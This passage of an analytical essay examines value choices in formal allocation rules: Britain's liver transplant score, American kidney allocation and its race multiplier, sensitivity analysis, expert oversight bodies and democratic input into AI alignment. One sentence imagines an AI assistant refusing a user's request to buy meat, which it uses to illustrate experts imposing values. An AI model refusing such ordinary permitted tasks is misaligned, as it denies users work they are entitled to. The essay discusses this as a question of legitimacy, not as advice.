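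The second problem, which nobody seems to have predicted, affected people with liver cancer. The score used separate statistical models for patients with and without cancer, built from different groups of people. As a result, adding cancer to an otherwise identical patient could lengthen the predicted survival without a transplant and so lower the score. Narayanan and colleagues report that cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. A statistician could read the models line by line, but the absurdity was not obvious from the individual coefficients, and someone had to run the same imaginary patient through both models to find it.

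The scheme's monitoring committee had noticed how few livers were being offered to cancer patients, according to a paper for NHS Blood and Transplant's liver advisory group that apparently dates from 2020. The 2022 update was meant to correct this. In March 2023, Attia, Rowe and colleagues reported the score's odd results to the wider medical profession in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, published in The Lancet. They called for algorithms that patients and doctors can understand. Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, liver specialists in Leeds and London, defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (2023). According to one reader's summary of their letter, they argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers, that cancer can return after an early transplant, and that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting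 list.

A Financial Times investigation, which Narayanan and colleagues summarize, brought the age problem to the general public in November 2023. It followed Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who learned by accident that the score existed. Her own liver doctors knew little about it. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she would not understand. She eventually found a web calculator, built by a surgeon who studies the score, and saw how the score treated someone of her age. She discovered that her doctors could not override the score and that she could not appeal against it. A national panel hears appeals about who may join the waiting list, but winning an appeal does not move a patient up the list.

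The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60. According to agediscrimination.info, younger patients had also waited longer under the old system, so the formula did not create the whole gap.

### The response in Britain

NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives. Its own figures only modestly support the second claim. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list ranged from 6 to 12 percent under the new scheme, compared with 10 to 11 percent before. Some years were better, but at least one was slightly worse. The country switched from regional to national sharing on the same day it adopted the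 formula, so the figures cannot show how much of any improvement came from the formula.

A formal review began collecting patients' views in early 2025. Seven patient groups submitted a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), which asked for an independent review of the calculation, reconsideration of the weight given to age, and some allowance for quality of life. A score based on survival gives no weight to suffering like that of one patient, who received a transplant at 27 and described planning suicide after two years on the list.

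The draft recommendations that September largely met these requests. In *NLOS*, its reply to the draft, the charity PSC Support welcomes proposals to introduce a score based on need, an appeals process and a public calculator, and to stop using age as an unadjusted variable. It also complains that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made to the scheme. In Manas (2025), *Medical Director Bulletin*, the organization announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, apparently the co-author of the critique in The Lancet, would help lead its implementation.

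As of early December 2026, no replacement for the score appears to be in use. The 25-page policy that took effect in October 2025 lists the 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor used to calculate the score. It omits the weights and the five-year window, which is the choice that matters most to a 25-year-old patient.

The same organization has just changed a simpler rule. On December 2 it announced much higher priority for children for adult donor hearts from the following week, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Children had ranked behind adults for these hearts and waited five times longer, and doctors and families had campaigned against the rule. It may have helped that parents could understand the rule without doing any calculations.

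### The American argument over kidneys

In the United States, the old kidney system relied heavily on waiting time. A kidney from a young donor could go to an older patient with few years left, while a young patient might get an older donor's kidney and later need another. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit that ran the system, started work on a replacement in 2003 and held several public debates, according to Stanford HAI, an AI research institute. Robinson's *Voices in the Code* describes how patients, surgeons, data scientists, officials and advocates argued and compromised over the new formula between 2004 and 2014.

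The early proposal ranked patients by "life years from transplant", or LYFT. It resembled the British score but covered a whole lifetime. It also counted a year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year with a working transplant, and that weight could change who got a kidney. Suppose one patient would live 10 years on dialysis or 15 with a transplant, and another would live two years or eight. With a weight of 0.8, the first gains 15 − 8 = 7 years and the second gains 8 − 1.6 = 6.4, so the first ranks higher. If a year on dialysis counts in full, the gains are five and six years, and the second ranks higher.

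Older patients stood to lose most because they usually have fewer years to gain, and many people thought it unfair to push them down the list. Others doubted the predictions or found the formula too complicated to explain. *Predicting patient survival after deceased donor kidney transplantation using flexible parametric modelling* points out that the models behind LYFT used data from transplants as far back as 1987, although surgery and drugs had improved since then. A later proposal would have matched most kidneys to patients close to the donor's age. The planners dropped it after federal officials warned that it would conflict with the law against age discrimination.

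The system that took effect in December 2014 relies much less on predicted survival. The 20% of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the 20% of patients likely to live longest, and waiting time largely determines who gets the rest. Waiting time now counts from the start of dialysis, even if a patient joins the list years later, which helps people whose doctors were slow to refer them. *The Kidney Allocation System* (Friedewald, 2013) says the system also gives fairer priority to patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys, and shares organs somewhat more widely between regions.

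Narayanan and colleagues admire the process, but they note that a far worse system stayed in place during the ten years of debate.

### A multiplier from outside the formula

The 2014 rules used the donor's race to help predict how long a kidney would last. They did not use the patient's race directly, but they relied on an estimate of kidney function that often did. A patient who is not yet on dialysis starts to collect waiting time when this estimate falls to 20. Laboratories calculate it from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Widely used versions of the formula then multiplied the result for Black patients, by 1.159 in a 2009 version, because Black participants in the original research had better kidney function on average at the same creatinine level.

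A Black patient whose estimate would be 18 without the multiplier has an estimate of 20.9 with it, which is too high to start collecting waiting time. Waiting time starts only when the unadjusted figure falls to 20/1.159, or about 17.3. If kidney function declines by 1.5 points a year, a Black patient starts collecting waiting time about 22 months later than a white patient with identical test results.

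This multiplier stayed in place through a decade of unusually open debate about the allocation formula. Pressure to remove it came largely from medical students and doctors who questioned the use of race in medicine generally, and some hospitals dropped it from 2017. In 2022 the national transplant network barred hospitals from using race-based estimates for the waiting list. It then gave them a year, starting in January 2023, to find patients who had lost waiting time. By March 2024 more than 14,000 Black patients had received extra waiting time, an average of about two years each.

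That correction is some of the best evidence in favor of formal rules. Because the threshold was explicit and laboratories had kept the test results, hospitals could work out when each patient's waiting time should have started. They could hardly have corrected for a doctor's unrecorded impression that someone was not yet ill enough. But the correction came too late for patients who had already died waiting.

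### What the procedures changed

Planners in both countries began with the same aim and were accused of age discrimination. The Americans proposed a lifetime horizon, which would have disadvantaged older patients, while the British used a five-year horizon, which disadvantaged younger ones. Neither accusation shows which horizon is right, but the Americans debated theirs before it affected who received a kidney.

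Both countries consulted, and the objection Britain received in 2015 was accurate and clearly written, so consultation alone does not explain the difference. The American objectors had more leverage because a federal law on age discrimination supported them and officials were prepared to invoke it. In Bovens's terms, PSC Support could speak to a forum that did not have to act on its objection.

Simulation had a similar limit, because a total can improve while one age group does worse. The British developers tested their alternatives for deaths and total life-years, and the benefit score did well on both. The planners could see a problem like this only if the test reported results by age. The American planners published forecasts for different groups of patients, so people could see whether they had a reason to object.

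Someone who accepted the kidney estimates without checking how they were calculated would have missed the race multiplier, even with good forecasts for each group. An auditor of the power-cut specification could make the same mistake by accepting a manufacturer's figure for how long ventilator batteries last. Finding such choices requires tracing each input to the people who produced it, even if they never thought they were writing an allocation rule.

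Two cases cannot prove that procedure made the difference. Dialysis can keep kidney patients alive for years, which makes a queue based on waiting time tolerable, but liver patients have no equivalent. Even American rules rank liver patients by their risk of dying on the waiting list, as the National Academies' *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (2022) explains. The countries also differ in their health systems and laws, and both formulas are well known partly because they interested journalists and scholars.

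The two cases also don't compare formulas with human judgment, although Britain's liver scheme allows a limited comparison. Livers from donors who die when their heart stops still go to transplant centers, where doctors choose the patient. These livers accounted for about a quarter of British liver transplants from deceased donors between March 2018 and September 2025. The charity PSC Support calls them a lifeline for some of its patients, because doctors can use them to help people who are still waiting under the scoring system. It wants centers to keep that discretion until a new formula has proved fair.

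## Sensitivity analysis and the disclosure of parameters

Sarah Meredith used a web calculator to learn how Britain's liver score treated people of her age. A calculator shows how a formula scores different patients, but contesting the formula requires changing its parameters, such as the five-year window. Sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs, including these parameters, to see which ones change the result. Outsiders can use it to find out which value choices in a specification are worth contesting.

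### Turning points in the power-cut example

Suppose the grid operator adds the 40 device users to its model, with a weight of w megawatt-hours for each one left without power. As in the original example, P then scores 100 + 40w and Q scores 120, and the lower score is better. P has the better score while w is below 0.5. With a limit of 110, P passes only while w is below 0.25. With a limit of 125, Q always passes, and P passes while w is below 0.625. The decision changes at these three values of w.

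A weight of 0.25 MWh means little to most people, but residents can judge it if it is described as the electricity 250 homes use in an evening hour, assuming each home uses one kilowatt-hour.

| Leaving one device user without power is as bad as cutting off this many other homes for an hour | Limit of 110 | Limit of 125 | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 250 | Only P passes | Both pass | P |
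| Between 250 and 500 | Both fail | Both pass | P |
| Between 500 and 625 | Both fail | Both pass | Q |
| More than 625 | Both fail | Only Q passes | Q |

A resident only has to choose a row. One who would say 1,000 homes and another who would say 5,000 want the same decision, so they don't need to agree on a number. The table also shows that the patients' group would have to contest the limit as well as w, because a high weight rules out both plans when the limit is 110.

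HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising spending, already requires officials to report switching values for the option they prefer. A switching value is how far a key number would have to move before an option stopped being value for money. If a benefit has no price, officials can work out what it would have to be worth for the proposal to break even, and then discuss whether it is worth that much.

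### How a verifier can find them

With two plans and one weight, the turning points take a minute of algebra. For larger models, Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, survey software that does the job. Engineers use it when they don't know a number such as a component's failure rate. Given a range of values, the software tries to prove that the specification holds throughout the range or fails throughout it. If neither is true, it can split the range and check each part, a process that *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019) describes as a series of verification problems. For plan P and a limit of 110, it might go like this:

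1. For weights from 0 to 1, P passes at some and fails at others, so the software splits the range at 0.5.
2. From 0.5 upward, P always fails. Below 0.5 the result is still mixed, so the software splits that part at 0.25.
3. From 0.25 up to 0.5, P always fails. Below 0.25, it always passes.

Turning points rarely fall on such neat fractions, so the software may stop once the undecided ranges make up a small enough share of the total, such as 5 percent. Each answer is proven for every value in a range, so it is stronger evidence than a few trial runs. The general problem is hard, and the first programs could handle only a few parameters, but Jansen and colleagues report that later ones can analyze models with millions of states and thousands of parameters.

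### Varying one input or all of them

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time, so it can miss important effects of changing inputs together. Suppose the operator starts with a limit of 110 and a weight of zero, so that only P passes. Raising only the weight to 0.7 makes both plans fail. Raising only the limit to 125 lets both pass, with P ahead. Making both changes leaves Q as the only plan that passes, a result that neither test would show.

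Changing a model's inputs one at a time explores a rapidly shrinking share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) calculate that with ten inputs, this method leaves more than 99.75 percent of the combinations unexplored. About a third of the 280 highly cited papers they reviewed used it anyway. The method is easy to interpret, and they suggest that some modelers avoid changing several inputs together because an honest range of results might be inconveniently wide.

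A global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together. It often reports a Sobol index for each input, which measures how much of the variance in the result would disappear, on average, if that input were known. For an input x and a result y, the first-order index is

S = Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y),

where E[y | x] is the average result when x is fixed and everything else varies.

Suppose every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the limit is equally likely to be 110 or 125. Plan P then passes 25 percent of the time with the lower limit and 62.5 percent with the higher one, or 43.75 percent overall. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of the result is 0.4375 × 0.5625 = 0.246. The variance of the two pass rates, 0.25 and 0.625, is 0.035, so the index for the limit is 0.035/0.246, or about 0.14. The same calculation gives 0.62 for the weight. The remaining 0.24 comes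 from the way the two inputs combine. A citizens' panel with time to discuss only one input should therefore discuss the weight.

These figures depend on the ranges someone chose. If the operator tested only weights from 0 to 0.2, P would pass every time, and neither input would seem to matter. It is also odd to give w a probability, because people disagree about w, whereas demand is uncertain. Saying that some weights are likelier than others amounts to saying whose opinion counts for more. Turning points avoid this problem because they don't need probabilities.

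### Auditing the people behind the model

*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) proposed sensitivity auditing to deal with choices like these. An audit examines how people built and used a model, as well as the numbers in it. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) sets out seven rules for an audit, which include looking for unstated assumptions, checking whether anyone has exaggerated or played down the uncertainty, and asking who stands to lose. Ideally, the people affected take part in the audit.

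An auditor of the power-cut model would ask who decided to stop at a weight of 0.2. The auditor might also ask why the operator considered only which districts to cut off, when it could have lent the 40 people spare batteries.

The 2012 paper describes an audit of a Dutch estimate that overhead power lines might cause about half an extra case of childhood leukemia a year. Reviewers found 35 assumptions behind the figure, some of which the original report had not stated. The assumptions likely to affect the result most were also among the hardest to justify. The most troublesome ones were in figures that the modelers had taken from other fields, much as the race multiplier in the American kidney rules came from laboratories.

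### Running every combination

Some choices, such as which records to leave out of a dataset, have no natural range of values to test. Multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, lists the plausible options for each choice and repeats the analysis with every combination. A small example would be publishing which power-cut plan wins under each of several utility normalizations.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, used the method on models that predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance. They considered nine design decisions, which gave 61,440 combinations. They scored each model's fairness by the largest gap between any two racial groups in true or false positive rates, on a scale from 0 (no gap) to 1 (the widest possible gap).

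The scores ranged from 0 to 1, and models that predicted about equally well often differed greatly in fairness. The most important decision was how to divide the data between training and testing, which explained 37.5 percent of the variation on its own. The combination of that decision and the cut-off for a positive prediction explained another 31 percent. Few critics of a welfare or insurance model would think to ask how its developers had split the data.

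Simson and colleagues then kept the models fixed and evaluated each one in 28 ways, varying which racial groups they compared, whether they left some groups out, and which people they tested on. For 94.5 percent of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart. A developer could publish only the best score. Simson and colleagues call this "fairness hacking".

Honest evaluators would probably disagree less than this. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01 percent of the data, so a few people could greatly change a score based on the widest gap. The 28 evaluations also include practices that Simson and colleagues strongly discourage, such as excluding minorities from the test. Someone has to decide which options are reasonable enough to include in a multiverse analysis, and that decision affects how fragile the result looks.

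### The same problem in AI evaluation

Developers often use one language model to judge whether another's answers are harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 versions of the judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm, on six models' answers to 400 test requests. Depending on the version, the judge called between 13.3 and 37.5 percent of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful. If the law had set a limit of 20 percent, DeepSeek V3 would have passed under three of the 12 versions.

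Results varied by up to 39.6 percentage points for requests involving copyright, compared with 4.3 for chemical and biological threats. The safest and least safe models kept their rankings, but some in the middle swapped places. Zhang had no human judgments to show which version was most accurate. Zhang suggests that developers publish the exact instructions and the range of results.

Research can settle some of these choices. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared ways of testing language models during training. They found that using several prompts was consistently useful, but that the best way to formulate a task depended on the model's size.

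An outsider who reruns an AI evaluation may also get a different result even if nothing about the test has changed. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge which of two models had answered each of 500 prompts better, then repeated the test unchanged. The overall score moved by about a point, but the outcome changed on 21.2 percent of the prompts. Critics therefore need to know how much results vary between identical runs before they attribute a difference to a hidden choice. A proof that plan P leaves less than 110 MWh unserved doesn't have this problem, because anyone who checks it will get the same answer.

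### What an outsider would need

The proposed registry for epsilon would publish one parameter. Contesting a whole specification takes more.

| What to publish | What a patients' group could do with it |
|---|---|
| The specification | See what a plan must do to pass |
| The world model | Check whether it includes device users |
| Each parameter, with a reason | Ask why w is 0.1 and who chose it |
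| Rejected alternatives | Find out why the operator turned down a limit of 125 |
| Version history | Notice if the limit rose after a bad winter |
| A means of rerunning the analysis | Try its own weight and limit |

American guidance from 2002, which Saltelli and colleagues quote, similarly argued for letting outsiders reproduce government analyses so that the public could assess "how much an agency's analytic result hinges on the specific analytic choices".

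Modelers tend to delete the alternatives they reject. The software that Ammann describes in the thesis for ARIA would keep abandoned versions alongside the finished model, but modelers would still have to write down why they abandoned them.

### Secrecy, cost and skill

A grid operator has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed model of the network could help someone attack it, and the addresses of people on ventilators are private. Companies may also want to protect a product. Lo Piano and colleagues mention a proprietary model of European policies on childhood obesity that the public could not examine.

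Publishing the turning points would reveal much less than publishing the model, since the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.625 don't show where any power line runs. The operator could also let people submit weights to a server that returned only the verdicts, much as Amsterdam ran journalists' tests on its confidential data. Ammann wants proofs that outsiders can check without seeing sensitive information. Such proofs could confirm the turning points, but only for the parameters the operator had agreed to vary.

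The amount of computation needed is often manageable. When Simson and colleagues analyzed a random 1 percent of their combinations, about 600 models, they identified the most important decisions almost as well as with all 61,440. Their ranking of the minor decisions was much worse with the small sample.

Skill may be scarcer than computing power. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) lists inadequate capacity and capability across the public sector as a problem with British appraisals, and a patients' group would usually have fewer analysts than a government department. *Transparent to whom?* argues that holding algorithms accountable requires a critical audience for the information. AI assistants can now do much of the programming, which should help a group that knows what it wants to test. Saltelli and colleagues recommend disclosing information in layers, so residents could start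 with the table of turning points while their technical adviser opened the full model.

### What the analysis can miss

Sensitivity analysis can vary only what the modeler wrote down, so it could not have varied w before the operator added device users to the model.

The range of values tested in a sensitivity analysis can also exclude the true value. According to Saltelli and colleagues, the safety model for a planned nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, in the United States, had 286 sub-models and assumed that water seeped through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimeter a year. Researchers then found traces of chlorine from atomic bomb tests at the depth of the repository, which implied a rate of about three meters a year. Testing every value in the assumed range would not have revealed this, because the model treated the rock as uniform and left out its cracks.

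Too much analysis can also hide a choice. An operator that published w among 61,440 scenarios would have disclosed it, but few residents would find it. Demands for more analysis can delay regulation too. When the White House proposed new standards for agencies' risk assessments in 2006, one critic saw an attempt to bog regulators down in the name of transparency. A regulator could avoid both problems by asking only for turning points within the range that people argue about.

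### Whether disclosure changes decisions

The evidence comes from individual cases, so it can't show how often disclosure works. In one case that Saltelli and colleagues cite, researchers listed 30 steps and assumptions behind an estimate of the cost of a major nuclear accident. Stakeholders who saw the assumptions largely rejected the model as a basis for policy, but the case doesn't show that any policy changed.

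The British Treasury changed its published method. In its 2025 review, it promised to make clear that officials should not use arbitrary thresholds for the ratio of benefits to costs, and the 2026 guide tells them not to reject a project just because its ratio is below a figure such as two. The government has also begun publishing the business cases for its projects, according to *New Green Book* (2026). But the Treasury ran the review itself, so its critics did not have to force it to respond.

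Other organizations have responded less. Researchers asked for tests of how far the PISA rankings, which compare 15-year-olds' skills across countries, depend on choices about data and method. Lo Piano and colleagues report that these requests went unanswered and that outsiders lacked the data to run the tests themselves. After critics challenged his climate review, Nicholas Stern produced a sensitivity analysis of it, which Lo Piano and colleagues consider weak.

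In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford criticize the assumption that people who can see a system also know how it works and can govern it. Suppose the patients' group reruns the power-cut model with a weight of 0.7 and a limit of 125, and finds that only plan Q passes. The operator may still carry out plan P if the regulator can ignore this result. A regulator required to respond must at least tell the group which row of the table it has chosen, and why.

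## Expert bodies that examine value choices for the public

A regulator can only answer questions that somebody asks, but most residents will never rerun the power-cut model, and a patients' group may have no member who could. One remedy is delegated scrutiny, in which an independent expert body examines technical choices for the public and explains them to people who can act on them.

An expert body needs access to the model, including the parts the operator keeps secret, and must be independent of whoever wrote it. It also has to publish its findings in plain language, and someone with power over the specification has to respond to them. An examiner with full access but no right to publish might warn the operator about the 40 device users without anyone else finding out.

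### Fiscal councils and budget forecasts

Economists can measure the record of fiscal councils, which check governments' budgets. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, counted 39 councils in 2016. A council typically checks the forecasts behind the budget, and often whether the budget obeys numerical limits on debt or deficits, but it doesn't decide how much the country should borrow. Some governments have to follow their council's view or explain why they disagree.

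Beetsma and colleagues analyzed official forecasts from 27 EU countries. After adjusting for lasting differences between countries and for unusual years, they found that having a council was associated with smaller errors in budget forecasts, by about 1 percent of GDP, or two-thirds of the average error. They found no clear effect on forecasts of economic growth. They suggest the results differ because a government can't stray far from the many other published growth forecasts, whereas few outsiders can forecast its budget. If so, an examiner is most useful where the modeler has a near-monopoly on information, as the vendor of the grid AI might.

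The evidence is tentative because the effect on budget forecasts is only weakly significant, and countries that already wanted honest budgets may have been more likely to create councils. Beetsma and colleagues also found signs that governments with councils comply better with fiscal rules.

They also found that governments under stricter fiscal rules made more optimistic budget forecasts, possibly to appear to comply. The grid operator could do the same to meet a precise limit. If it lowered its demand forecast by 12 MWh, the unserved energy calculated for plan Q would fall from 120 to 108 MWh. Q would then meet the 110 MWh limit, and the proof would still be valid.

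### Britain's Climate Change Committee

Parliament created the Climate Change Committee in 2008 to advise on how fast Britain should cut its emissions, a question that openly involves values. The committee recommends legal limits on emissions and reports on progress every year, and the government has to reply.

Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026) examined the government's replies to 592 recommendations made between 2009 and 2020 in *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*. The government accepted 23 percent of the recommendations, and hardly any in full. It rejected nearly half and was non-committal about the rest, according to CAST's summary of the research, *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations* (2025).

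The government was more likely to accept recommendations without quantitative targets, possibly because ministers are reluctant to commit to a number. It was also nearly five times as likely to accept a repeated recommendation on adapting to climate change as a new one.

These figures count minor and major recommendations equally, and written acceptance does not prove that the government acted. The committee has had more success with the main limits. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) records that Britain met the first three and that the government followed the committee's advice in proposing the latest one. It also found credible plans for only 44 percent of the cuts needed to reach the country's 2030 target. Voters can compare the advice, the government's reply and the actual emissions without running a climate model.

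### NICE and its Citizens Council

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises Britain's health service on which treatments are worth their cost, went further and asked members of the public about values. It set up a Citizens Council in 2002 because it accepted that its committees had "no particular legitimacy" to decide what patients and taxpayers value (Charlton, 2019, *NICE and Fair*).

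NICE's Citizens Council had 30 members, and NICE paid them £150 a day to meet for three days twice a year, according to Gulland's *NICE proposals for citizens council condemned by patients* (2002). NICE chose members to reflect the population, and they served for three years. They worked like a jury on a general question set by NICE, such as whether the severity of a disease should affect decisions, and never considered individual treatments. NICE's board then decided how to use their report, according to iDSI's *The NICE Citizens Council* (2016). Patients' representatives called the council a "toothless tiger" before it had met.

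It had some influence. NICE drew on its reports for a set of 13 ethical principles, published in 2005, which guided the committees that judged treatments. *Citizens at the Centre*, a book about the early meetings, concludes that members enjoyed the work and NICE found uses for the first four reports, but that the reports did not set out and reconcile the values of ordinary citizens.

The council last met in 2015. It is unclear why NICE stopped using it, but Charlton describes how fixed rules had gradually replaced general principles. From 2009, for example, NICE would accept a higher price for drugs that extended the lives of dying patients, normally by at least three months. In practice, the limit rose to £50,000 per year of healthy life. NICE never published a basis for the criteria, and several people Charlton interviewed thought the £50,000 figure came from a political need to approve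 a particular drug.

NICE also changed a discount rate before asking the council about it. After an outcry over a drug for a rare childhood cancer, it decided in 2011 that some long-term health benefits could be discounted at 1.5 percent a year instead of 3.5. At the lower rate, a healthy year 50 years from now is worth almost half as much as one today, instead of 18 percent as much. The council gave the change qualified support several months later, but was reluctant to list definitively when the lower rate should apply.

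Ministers have since taken control of NICE's most important number, its cost-effectiveness threshold. NICE has normally accepted treatments that cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per extra year of healthy life. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* argues that an elected government should set this threshold because it determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments. The proposal followed a trade deal in which Britain agreed to raise the threshold and the United States agreed not to tax British medicines, according to Pulse Today's *Government opens consultation to give it power over NICE thresholds*. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government to implement changes to NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* reports that most responses to the consultation opposed the change. The government went ahead in March 2026, and NICE had already agreed to raise the threshold to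 £25,000 to £35,000 once the new power was in place.

This is an improvement by Bovens's democratic criterion, because voters can remove a minister but not NICE's board. But the government also proposed that NICE should no longer have to consult on changes a minister orders. Paying more for new drugs leaves less for other care, and the patients who lose that care may never learn why.

### Capture, shared assumptions and abolition

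Examiners can come to depend on the people they examine. Until 2006, independent academics reviewed all the evidence on each treatment that NICE considered. NICE then introduced a faster process in which the manufacturer assembles the evidence and the academics check it. Charlton argues that the academics now effectively have to disprove the manufacturer's case. Examiners who started from the vendor's world model would have a similar problem, and might check every equation without asking about ventilators.

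Experts can also miss a value choice because everyone in their field makes it the same way. NICE excludes a treatment's effect on economic productivity from its calculations. The exclusion is defensible, since counting productivity could favor people with jobs. But the rule appeared 45 pages into a 95-page manual, which presented it as a technical requirement, so the committees were unlikely to debate it.

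Governments can weaken or abolish bodies that criticize them. The American working group on the cost of carbon had no statute to protect it, and President Trump disbanded it twice. Britain's climate committee has a statute, but its annual budget fell by 14.7 percent between 2014–15 and 2016–17, according to IEMA's *UK government warned of legal action for ignoring climate watchdog*. Beetsma and colleagues found that newer fiscal councils are more likely than older ones to have legal protection for their independence and budgets, though some lack money and staff.

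### What the AI institutes examine

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is probably the closest existing body to an expert examiner for AI. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* promised "publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems". The institute studies technical questions, such as how much AI can help with cyberattacks and how well developers' safeguards work. It is not a regulator and does not decide how much risk is acceptable.

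The AI Security Institute publishes some results about named models, including an evaluation of the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also works with Britain's security agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), so it has good reasons to keep some findings secret. Its choice of what to test is partly a value choice, because ministers are less likely to hear about harms that it does not measure.

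The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office on testing general-purpose models. The panel can also alert the office if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. Deciding what deserves an alert requires some value judgment, but the panel doesn't set the acceptable level of risk. Its members must publish their financial and other interests and keep companies' information confidential.

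The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department renamed it in 2025, dropping "safety" from the title and emphasizing voluntary testing and national security. The center has published evaluations of Chinese models, but deciding how much risk is acceptable for the public is not among its main tasks. The Star reported that by May 2026 the Trump administration was considering vetting rules for AI models, somewhat similar to the British approach.

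Any of these bodies might find a fault in the grid AI, but none has a clear duty to examine whether 110 MWh is the right limit or to consult the people who would lose power.

### Should experts decide?

Some philosophers would let ethics experts choose the constraints on AI systems, while others would leave the choice to the people affected. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares the arguments for each side.

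One argument for democracy is that people know their own interests better than experts do. Another relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of 101 voters independently has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But real voters influence one another, so their judgments aren't fully independent, and if each had a 40 percent chance, the majority would be right about 2 percent of the time. The theorem could also apply to a vote among 101 experts. Finally, the theorem assumes that there is a right answer, which people who favor democracy because of moral uncertainty may doubt.

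Steingrüber and Baum find an argument about coercion more promising. If nobody can prove which values are correct, experts who build their own values into an AI may be forcing those values on others without justification. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce its user if she can easily use another assistant or go to a shop. The argument is stronger for a power cut, because the 40 device users cannot switch to another grid.

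Democratic procedures also have to be justified, because somebody has to decide who votes and how, and people may reasonably reject those rules. If a procedure includes only what everyone accepts, the result may be too weak to constrain an AI.

Experts could answer the charge of arbitrariness by using a method for moral uncertainty. They would give each moral view a probability, multiply that probability by how much better the view rates one option than another, and add up the results. Suppose they give a 70 percent chance to a view that rates plan P 20 points better than plan Q, and a 30 percent chance to a view that rates Q 100 points better than P. After weighting, P gains 14 points and Q gains 30, so they would choose Q. However, this method requires putting different moral views on one scale, which raises the same difficulty as adding up different people's preferences.

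Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgment with public participation. They also dispute the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov's argument that current proposals for democratic AI use undemocratic procedures. Schuster and Kilov discuss collecting moral judgments from crowds, training on human feedback, and training on written principles. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these methods put values into an AI but don't determine whose values to use. A company could use any of them with principles chosen by voters or by experts.

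The distinction is sound, but the methods are not neutral, because training on human feedback can combine people's preferences by Borda count even if nobody voted for that rule. If a company has no separate public procedure, its raters and training method determine the value choices by default.

### How much power the public gets

The "Democracy Levels" framework ranks procedures by how much power an organization hands over. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) models the framework on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The examples in the table apply the framework to the power-cut limit.

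| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The operator picks 110 MWh |
| 1 | Informs the decision | Residents recommend a limit, and the operator decides what to do with it |
| 2 | Produces a decision that applies unless the organization changes or vetoes it by a set procedure | The residents' limit takes effect unless the operator vetoes it |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The operator has to use the residents' limit if it is feasible |
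| 4 | Starts automatically under agreed conditions | A new panel meets after any shortage that harms a device user |
| 5 | Also governs when and how such processes happen | Democratic bodies decide what triggers a panel and how it works |

NICE's Citizens Council fits level 1, since NICE chose the questions and could ignore the answers. So does an experiment in which Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI. Anthropic trained a research model on the results and later used one of the principles in training a model it released.

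A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn against binding an organization to a decision by people who were uninformed or unrepresentative. They therefore also assess the quality of the process, the organization's ability to carry out the decision, and public trust. The question put to the panel also limits what it can change. For example, a level 3 panel that may choose only the number of megawatt-hours cannot add device users to the world model.

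### Citizens' panels with expert advice

NICE again consults the public, through a program called NICE Listens. *Focusing On What Matters Most* (Murray and Shah, 2025) describes five workshops that NICE held in 2023 on how to choose topics for its guidance. Fifty-five people questioned specialists, ranked criteria such as health inequalities and cost, and discussed trade-offs between them. They wanted NICE to consider several criteria, which is useful guidance but falls far short of specifying how much weight each should get. Another panel discussed how much extra weight to give treatments for severe diseases, but NICE had already introduced a formula for this.

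Panels have limits that expert advice cannot remove. Baker, Mason and colleagues (2021) note in *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* that good discussion requires small groups, which may leave out important views, and that published studies often don't explain how a group reached its conclusion. Surveys can include many more people, but averaging their answers hides their disagreements and reasons.

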